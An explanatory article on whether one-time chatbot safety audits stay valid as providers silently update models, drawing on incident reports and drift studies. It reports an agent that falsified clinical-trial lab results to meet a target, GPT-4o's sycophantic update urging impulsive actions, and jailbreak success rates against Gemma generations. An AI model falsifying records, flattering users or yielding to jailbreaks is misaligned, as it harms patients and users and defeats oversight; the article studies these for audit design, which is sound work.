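# Whether a one-time safety audit of a chatbot can support continuous monitoring as its model is updated

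## What a chatbot safety audit covers and what can change afterwards

A chatbot safety audit systematically tests whether a chatbot meets stated safety expectations, such as refusing to help build a weapon or directing a suicidal user to help. An outside body may run the audit, or a company team separate from the one building the product. The results describe the chatbot as it was during the test. Companies keep changing their chatbots after release, sometimes more than once a week and often without announcing it, so an audit from March may describe a version that is no longer available in June. The obvious remedy is continuous monitoring, which means checking often enough to detect a change in safety soon after it happens. How far a single audit can support such monitoring depends first on what the auditors tested.

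### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine language models with other components. Before the user's first message, the company adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions on tone, conduct and current facts. Filters check the input and output. A search component may fetch web pages and add them to the model's input. A router sends each request to a particular model and bank of servers. The app adds other features, such as memory of earlier chats and the user's settings. These parts make up the deployed system, and any of them can affect an answer.

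Software developers reach the same models through the application programming interface, or API. A developer's program sends text to the company's servers, usually with a system prompt the developer has written, and names the model it wants. The name may be a snapshot, which identifies one version that should never change, or an alias, which the company can point to newer versions. Auditors like the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but it leaves out much of what users encounter. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains in *System prompts* that its apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which it updates periodically, and that these updates do not apply to the API. It publishes one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others.

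Test results can differ between a chatbot's app and its API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and graded the replies for behaviour such as flattery, escalation and referral to outside help. They tested two generations of ChatGPT, both in the app and through API endpoints that OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

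Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It pairs a post about a personal dispute with a rewritten version that reverses the moral positions, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on this benchmark in the app. An auditor who tests only the API cannot assume that the app behaves at least as well. Some of the gap may come from different model versions, since outsiders cannot confirm that the app and API serve the same one. Apps and APIs also differ in web search. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*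 (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, they displayed different web pages as their sources, and sometimes only one of them displayed any.

### Audits, reviews of procedures, and monitoring

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of an AI system against what people claim about it, expect of it or require of it. The expectations can come from law, standards bodies or ethical principles, and for a quantitative audit the auditor has to turn each one into something measurable. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance", but an internal unit can produce a valuable audit if it has enough power and independence.

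Audits also differ in what they examine. Behavioural tests send prompts to the chatbot and score its replies. Procedural reviews examine who at the company may edit the system prompt, who must approve the edit, which tests a new version has to pass and what happens when it fails one. Diakopoulos associates procedural reviews with case studies, journalism and even ethnography, because the reviewer has to establish who knew what and when. Neither kind of audit can replace the other, because a chatbot may pass every behavioural test while one employee could still rewrite its instructions overnight, and a company with careful procedures may still lack a test for a fault in its next version.

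An audit ends with a report, whereas monitoring repeats a check at short intervals or runs it continuously, so that someone is alerted when the result changes. Diakopoulos counts continuous checking as one way to time an audit after release, alongside periodic audits and audits that respond to a particular event. A check that runs every hour has to use few resources, so it usually covers much less than a full audit.

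### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a company can make after release into three layers. At the model layer, the company changes the weights through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another), or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money). At the system layer, it leaves the weights alone and changes the system prompt, filters, search, tools, routing, or the amount of computation used for each answer. At the surface layer, where users interact with the chatbot, it may serve the app and the API differently or swap one model for another mid-conversation.

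A change at any layer is a silent update if it affects the answers users get and the company does not publicly tie it to a named version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules apply mostly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system around it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) add in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that a different processor, a new version of low-level software, a compiler optimisation or a routing error can also alter the output, possibly without anyone making a decision about the chatbot.

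### What went wrong in 2025

OpenAI changed the model layer when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account of the update, explains that the company combined several changes in one round of training, including a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

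Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of maths, coding and chat quality; safety evaluations that dealt mostly with malicious users; hands-on sessions with expert testers; and a trial with a small number of users. No evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the scores looked good and the trial users liked the model. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

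The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. An auditor testing GPT-4o throughout that week would have tested at least three different systems under the same name.

A new system prompt, the instructions a chatbot is given, can quickly change its behaviour without a full update, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025). Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed three times in 2025 because of its instructions. In February, an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI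 chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*), and eWeek adds that code reviewers missed the change. Users found the line because xAI left the prompt open to inspection, and the company then removed it.

Early on 14 May, someone at xAI made another unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person responsible got around it, as xAI admitted in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The replies were public and users noticed them at once, but xAI didn't explain them until nearly two days after the edit. It promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks on edits and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team,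 according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial…* (2025).

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. Accounts of the cause differ. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a line, added to the system prompt over a weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In a later statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update on the night of 7 July that restored discarded instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it did not mention any check that the update had passed before going live. If xAI's account is right, requiring approval for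 every prompt edit might not have helped, because the instructions arrived inside other code.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine rebalancing of traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, and about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. In late August, two more bugs disrupted how the model picks tokens, and one of them put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

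Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and release to small groups first. These missed the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints until late in the month, and privacy controls limited how much of the conversations engineers could see. Anthropic reported worse answers but no safety failures. The episode still matters to auditors because a finding about Sonnet 4's weights could have been correct even during the hour when about one request in six went to a server set up for something else.

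Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 through changes to a product. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept erasing earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and added a system-prompt line that capped the length of replies. The new line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which it caused a 3% drop. Users again reported the problems, and an auditor testing through the API would not have found them because the API was unaffected.

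Most of these faults were discovered because people saw bad answers and complained, so the record is biased toward faults that users notice and dislike. People who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch liked it. If a chatbot became slightly more willing to help with something dangerous, the users who wanted that help would have no reason to report it.

### Four answers

Some laws treat an audit as valid for a fixed period, such as a year, after which the company must commission another. People who favour a fixed period value its predictability, since companies and auditors can plan and budget for the next audit. Nobody has to prove that the product has changed or argue about how much.

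Others treat an audit as valid until the product changes materially. Abraham and Bucknall observe that existing frameworks use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change, mostly without defining them, and they want to replace these terms with defined triggers. A large enough shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a drift in outputs would require updated documentation, and an edit to a component such as the system prompt would require a logged disclosure.

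Advocates of continuous automated testing argue that users have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint is the same one as yesterday. If changes are frequent and unannounced, nobody outside the company knows what it is serving between tests, and on the strict version of this view only constant testing is enough. Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok and Claude incidents as grounds for a test cheap enough to run all the time. In response to its own bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

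The remaining answer is that tests from outside never suffice, however often they run, because they can show that the replies have changed but not why. Wang and colleagues come closest to this view. They tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and varying the sampling and reasoning settings, but the gap in accuracy remained. They argue that outside researchers who cannot intervene at a particular layer cannot tell a new model version from a revised prompt or a change elsewhere in the system. On this view, auditors need access to the company's components and records. Diakopoulos argues that the right level of access depends on the audit's purpose. He calls the ability to send inputs and observe outputs the minimum, and adds that access to weights, source code and training procedures can widen what an audit can cover.

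## How long the findings of an audit stay true

These four answers depend on different guesses about how quickly a finding goes out of date. Researchers can check these guesses by running the same test at two different times and comparing the results. They have done this with chatbots, the models behind them, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. Not all of their tests measure safety.

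### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. One of their eight tasks tested safety, using 100 questions that the models should not have answered directly. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. When the researchers put the questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, and GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. By June, the results of a March audit would have overstated how often GPT-4 answered these questions and, without the jailbreak, slightly understated how often GPT-3.5 did.

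The paper became better known for its maths results, which seemed to show GPT-4 getting much worse at recognising prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the first version, traced the drop to the choice of questions. All 500 test numbers were prime, and GPT-4 had switched from almost always guessing "prime" to almost always guessing "composite". Chen and colleagues have since added 500 composite numbers and still report a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. The critics had also tested composites, but they left out any with a small factor, whereas more than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even and so easy to spot.

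The critics also distinguished between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. Capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months and which the company doesn't repeat. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that the company repeats regularly. A safety audit mostly measures behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request or how it replies to someone in distress, so its findings depend on the part of the model that is easiest to change.

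### The same audit over thirteen months

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have their AI hiring tools independently audited for bias, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a language model bought from a provider behaves the same for that long.

Each prompt told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. The start-up, an AI tool for learning languages, stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled two genders and six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), with three names for each combination. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute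 of Technology). Facchini used a factorial design, combining every name with every university to produce 216 founders, and asked each model about each founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model.

The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, exactly a year later, covered six: the only original model still available, the successors to all four, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, a third wave ran six models on six different start-up pitches. The three waves totalled 248,400 calls.

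Three of the four original models had been withdrawn by the second wave. Facchini had used DeepSeek-V3.1 through the hosting company Together AI, which withdrew it from that service on 14 May 2026. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name, which referred to a dated snapshot. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down that snapshot on 14 January 2027.

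GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both 2025 and 2026, but the amounts changed. Founders from elite universities received 16,950 euros more on average in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026, when a typical investment was about 120,000 euros. Facchini reports these differences as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The premium for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. French names had an advantage of 0.30 over White American names in 2025 and none in 2026. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

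The four changes just described are all statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation. But the calls used only 36 names, and the model treated some names differently from others of the same gender and origin. When Facchini took the name as the unit, no single change remained significant after correction for testing nine effects at once, though a joint test found that the nine effects taken together differed between the two years (p = 0.005). When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks after the second wave, the elite premium was almost unchanged at 0.38. GPT-4.1's pattern of bias therefore seems to have shifted moderately over the year, by more than it varies over a few weeks. A further test ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.2, so a 2025 finding that GPT-4.1 favours elite universities would still have been correct a year later.

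All four successors also favoured elite founders, but each pattern of bias differed from its predecessor's. DeepSeek's changed the most. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only 9,403 euros more. An auditor who rechecked only the gap in amounts would have seen a large improvement, even though elite founders' advantage in getting funded at all had grown. Google's successor had a smaller gap than its predecessor, and Mistral's was about the same in euros. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly twice the gap of GPT-4.1 when both were tested on the same day, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

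Some of the newer models' results also changed while their names stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and can't say how much of this was noise.

### A shared bias and a dated measurement

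The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. It also held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the third wave, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the premium is common to a class of models, probably because companies train them on similar data, in which investors reward elite degrees. But each measurement covers one model on one date, so when the provider changes or retires that model, the bias persists and the measurement is no longer current evidence of it.

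Facchini builds this into a theory of "evidence anchoring", based on two questions about any audit finding: whether the property belongs to a single model or a whole class, and whether the organisation that has to answer for the system also decides when the model changes. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers controls the changes, so an old audit can stay valid until the company alters something. A company that rents a model does not control the changes, and its evidence can expire in two ways. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for instance with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

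Providers' own documents describe changes to the system around an unchanged model, as well as the replacement of a model under the same name. OpenAI says that it changes the configuration of its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which could alter the result of a safety audit. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and kept the old name working. It announced the switch in a changelog but not in the model's replies.

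Facchini also compared how much warning the providers promise with how much they gave.

| Provider | Stated notice for generally available models | What happened to the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
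| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date on record |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice for only two providers, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. The promises appear instead in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. Even a provider that kept to the longest promised notice period could retire a model well within the year for which a New York audit serves as evidence.

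The study has several weaknesses as evidence about chatbot safety. It measures bias in investment decisions, and Facchini doesn't claim that the elite premium is unfair. The calls went through APIs without a system prompt, so they tested the models without the rest of a chatbot. In the first wave, Facchini's software did not record which model had answered. The only evidence that the 2025 results for GPT-4.1 came from that model is therefore that the code requested it, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company later changed how it served the model or substituted another. For Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of anything else that changed in that time.

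Facchini also wrote three of the four hypotheses in their current form after collecting the first two waves, and describes the results for those three as a check on whether the data fit the theory. Facchini chose the elite premium as a test case because the bias was large and present in every model. Its persistence therefore shows that some flaws are shared across companies and generations, but not that most are.

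### Safety from one version to the next

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios, each with a job, a set of rules and a performance target that is hard to meet without breaking the rules. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 on the grounds that their records might contain data entry errors. Every scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it an incentive to do so. Four language models acting as judges scored each run from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation.

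The researchers ran nine models and their successors through the same scenarios. Violations fell in five families and rose in four.

| Family | Earlier version | Later version | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B | 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 | 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
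| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 | 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 | 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max | 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The count of five against four is weak evidence, because with only 40 scenarios, most of the differences could be due to the choice of scenarios. In the violation rate, only the increases in Grok and GPT clearly exceed this uncertainty. These are safety regressions, where a later version does worse than an earlier one on the same test. On average severity, GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro clearly improved. The scenarios are artificial, no human checked the judge models' scores, and an agent that falsifies records under pressure is a different problem from a chatbot that gives a user bad advice.

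Two comparisons of successive chat models use harmful requests. In one, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, that tried to get a model to help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The researchers sent the prompts through APIs to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to a successor of each. Trained annotators rated the harmfulness of the replies without knowing which model had produced them. The prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and somewhat less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

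The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Ford and colleagues put GPT's overall increase at 8 percentage points, but the rates they list for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are more than 20 points apart. Part of the increase may reflect a change in style, because the newer GPT and Claude models flatly refused fewer prompts. The annotators' scale counts a flat refusal as harmless, so a model that answers more prompts has more chances to write something harmful. Claude was the safest model family in both rounds, and Pixtral was the least safe.

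*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight chat models. Mitra ran them on rented hardware, so no provider could change anything between tests. An evolutionary search combined 400 harmful requests with tactics such as role play, disguised text and claims of authority, and kept the most successful attacks. A small model judged whether each reply was harmful. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4.

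Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every Gemma 3 result was worse than every result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, and Mitra has withdrawn the significance claims in the paper's first version. That version also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The models also differ in size, from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, and a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" labels it checked. Still, Gemma 3 also did worst when Mitra sent the 400 requests without any attack, which makes it less likely that the search program produced the pattern. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four.

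Success rates for some kinds of harm changed more than the averages did. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rate rose from 17% in Gemma 2 to 80% in Gemma 3, and was still 53% in Gemma 4. Mitra also tried the attacks collected against each generation on the other generations, where they rarely worked. Against Gemma 3, attacks collected from other generations succeeded about 5% to 7% of the time, while those developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 34% of the time. An auditor who rechecked Gemma 3 using only the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have thought it much safer than it was.

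### Drift from day to day

Companies release new versions every few months, but a chatbot can also change between releases. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) looked for such changes in consumer apps. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms by their long-term effect on the country, which produced 16,500 judgments. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

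The judgments were mostly stable. On a scale from −5 to +5, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day. The difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days for every chatbot except Mistral's. In general, waiting almost a month changed an answer less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

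Vasilyev identified three changes in the services. On 27 September, Mistral moved his account to a new version of its app. The most visible sign was a renamed menu option, but the chatbot's comments also became three to four times longer, its scores moved closer to zero and its stated confidence dropped by about a point out of five. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff. On six days in September it gave August 2026 instead, its comments were longer and its expectations for the reforms were lower. It returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

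Claude Opus 5 behaved differently on five days between 15 and 21 September. It gave many more scores of zero, hedged about twice as often and was less confident, then returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. He chose the five days after looking at the data, which can make noise look like an event, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. An auditor who tested Opus 5 on 16 September would have seen unusual behaviour that was absent the next day.

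Vasilyev measured political judgments, and a chatbot could become more cautious about presidents without changing how it responds to a suicidal user. But the study shows that a consumer chatbot can be steady for weeks and then change overnight, and that people will notice only if they are already asking it the same questions every day.

### What an old audit is still good for

It can be reasonable to keep using an audit after the product has changed. Some flaws are common to many models and persist when a model is replaced, as the elite premium did. Differences between companies can also last. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus, GPT and GLM had the fewest violations, in the same order, among both the earlier and later versions. Ford and colleagues found the same families at the top and bottom both times.

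Newer versions also tend to be safer on some tests. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found this for chatbots in general, with Grok as the notable exception. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found fewer violations in more recent models, most consistently in the Claude and GPT families and less consistently in Gemini and Qwen. If newer versions were reliably safer, an old audit would somewhat understate the current product's safety, and people who relied on it would be more cautious than necessary.

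The general trend toward safer versions isn't dependable enough to rely on for a particular product's next update. Two of Li and colleagues' nine model families became clearly less safe from one version to the next. The trend also depends on the test. The mental-health audit, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5 among its pairs, found newer versions safer outside the Grok family, but Ford and colleagues found that harmful prompts worked more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found only a weak link between safety and model version in real health conversations with ChatGPT.

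Good results are the riskiest to carry forward. A company that approved GPT-5.1 because it broke the rules in only 6% of runs would have moved to a successor that broke them in 21%, even though GPT still ranked second among the nine families. Bad results can also become outdated. When Gemma 4 came out, the warning about cybercrime based on Gemma 3 was no longer accurate, but the warning about misinformation still was. A reader could not have predicted from an audit of Gemma 3 alone which warning would last.

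This is also a problem for Facchini's proposal to audit a whole class of models so that the evidence still applies when a provider replaces one of them. To know that a flaw belongs to the class, auditors have to find it in several models and then in their successors, and by then they have repeated the audit many times. It is reasonable to use a single audit to choose between companies when the gap is as wide as the one between Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, and to decide what to test first in the next version. Once the model has changed, a specific failure rate has to be measured again, as does any pass based on it.

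## Recording what was audited and noticing when it changes

An auditor who returns to a chatbot after six months needs to know exactly what the first audit tested and whether the company still serves it. With ordinary software, both are easy to establish. A report of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and an audit of a device's firmware can give the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if any part of the file changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that hosted AI models have no equivalent. It splits every audit claim in two: that the auditors found some property in a particular configuration, and that anyone who later uses the same model name will reach that configuration. The first can be true even when nobody can establish the second. If a later auditor gets a different result under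 the same name, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the company may have changed the system.

### The audit record

If a later test gives a different result, a good record of the audit can rule out some explanations other than a change to the model, though it can't stop the company from changing the chatbot.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The name requested, the name returned with each reply, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias |
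| Date | The time of every request |
| Access route | App or API, hosting company, account type, region, and numerical precision if the host discloses it |
| System prompt | The full text, or a note that the auditor could not see it |
| Settings | Temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), reasoning effort, length limits, search and memory |
| Test version | The exact prompts and scoring rubric, and the versions and instructions of any auditor and judge models |
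| Transcripts | Every prompt and reply in full, including errors and malformed answers |

The first wave of Facchini's audit of investment decisions did not log which model answered. A year later, Facchini could prove that the prompts had not changed, because the software had saved them and the two files were identical byte for byte. For three of the four models, the providers' billing records from September 2025 also roughly matched the number of tokens sent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so Facchini could not check GPT-4.1 this way. From the second wave on, the software logged the requested and returned model names for every call.

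Auditors need to record settings just as carefully, because they can't always use the same ones for every model. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where possible, but Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept a temperature setting, and users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3.7 Flash. If the record lists only "default settings", a later auditor won't know whether the defaults have changed.

Facchini also had reason to keep every reply. Of the 248,400 replies, 251 did not follow the requested format, and Facchini recovered all of them from the raw text. In one model's run, the malformed replies were concentrated among certain kinds of founder and certain hours, so discarding them would have biased the result. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a procedure for checking models served by outside hosts, likewise keeps every reply. It also fixes the prompts, the answer categories and the number of repetitions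 before the auditors query the model, so they can't adjust the test to the results.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool whose logging method auditors could copy. For each call, the tool stores the time, model, temperature and random seed, along with hashes of the prompt and reply. A reviewer can use the hashes to check whether someone has altered a saved text, but can't reconstruct the text from them. The tool keeps the full text only if the user asks it to. An audit meant for later comparison always needs the full text, partly so that a new judge model can rescore the old replies.

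When a language model conducts the audit, the record should also include that model's set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model probes another model for bad behaviour. Giving the auditor an outside codebase to work with sometimes reduced the bad behaviour it drew out, and giving it transcripts of the other model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit. A chatbot could therefore appear safer in a re-audit because the auditor had different materials.

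The hosting company matters because two hosts can offer different products under the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI discloses that it serves one of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, in a compressed format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing their precision. Ferrara (2026) warns in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that companies usually evaluate a model at full precision and rarely recheck the compressed version that the public uses.

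### Matching a safety report to a model

Even a complete record describes only what the auditor could see. To find out how much companies disclose, Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the app and the API, model retirement, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The companies averaged 44% of the available points. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8.

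| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot tested, named in the safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
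| The snapshot currently behind the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row has a smaller total because only seven of the nine companies run both an API and a consumer chatbot. Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link a chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence. An unbroken chain would connect the model that answers a request, the snapshot described in the safety report and the content policy that applied to it.

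GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, but its published safety scores can't be matched to a specific version. OpenAI's 40-page system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, gives safety scores by category for several variants, with names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor repeated one of the card's tests on the August snapshot and got a worse score, the model might have become less safe, or the auditor might have tested a different version from the one in the card. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they apply to the whole service rather than to particular snapshots.

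Anthropic came closest to linking its published evaluations to the model customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those figures help estimate the worst case, but they don't describe the released product. Outsiders also can't confirm that the API serves the snapshot it names.

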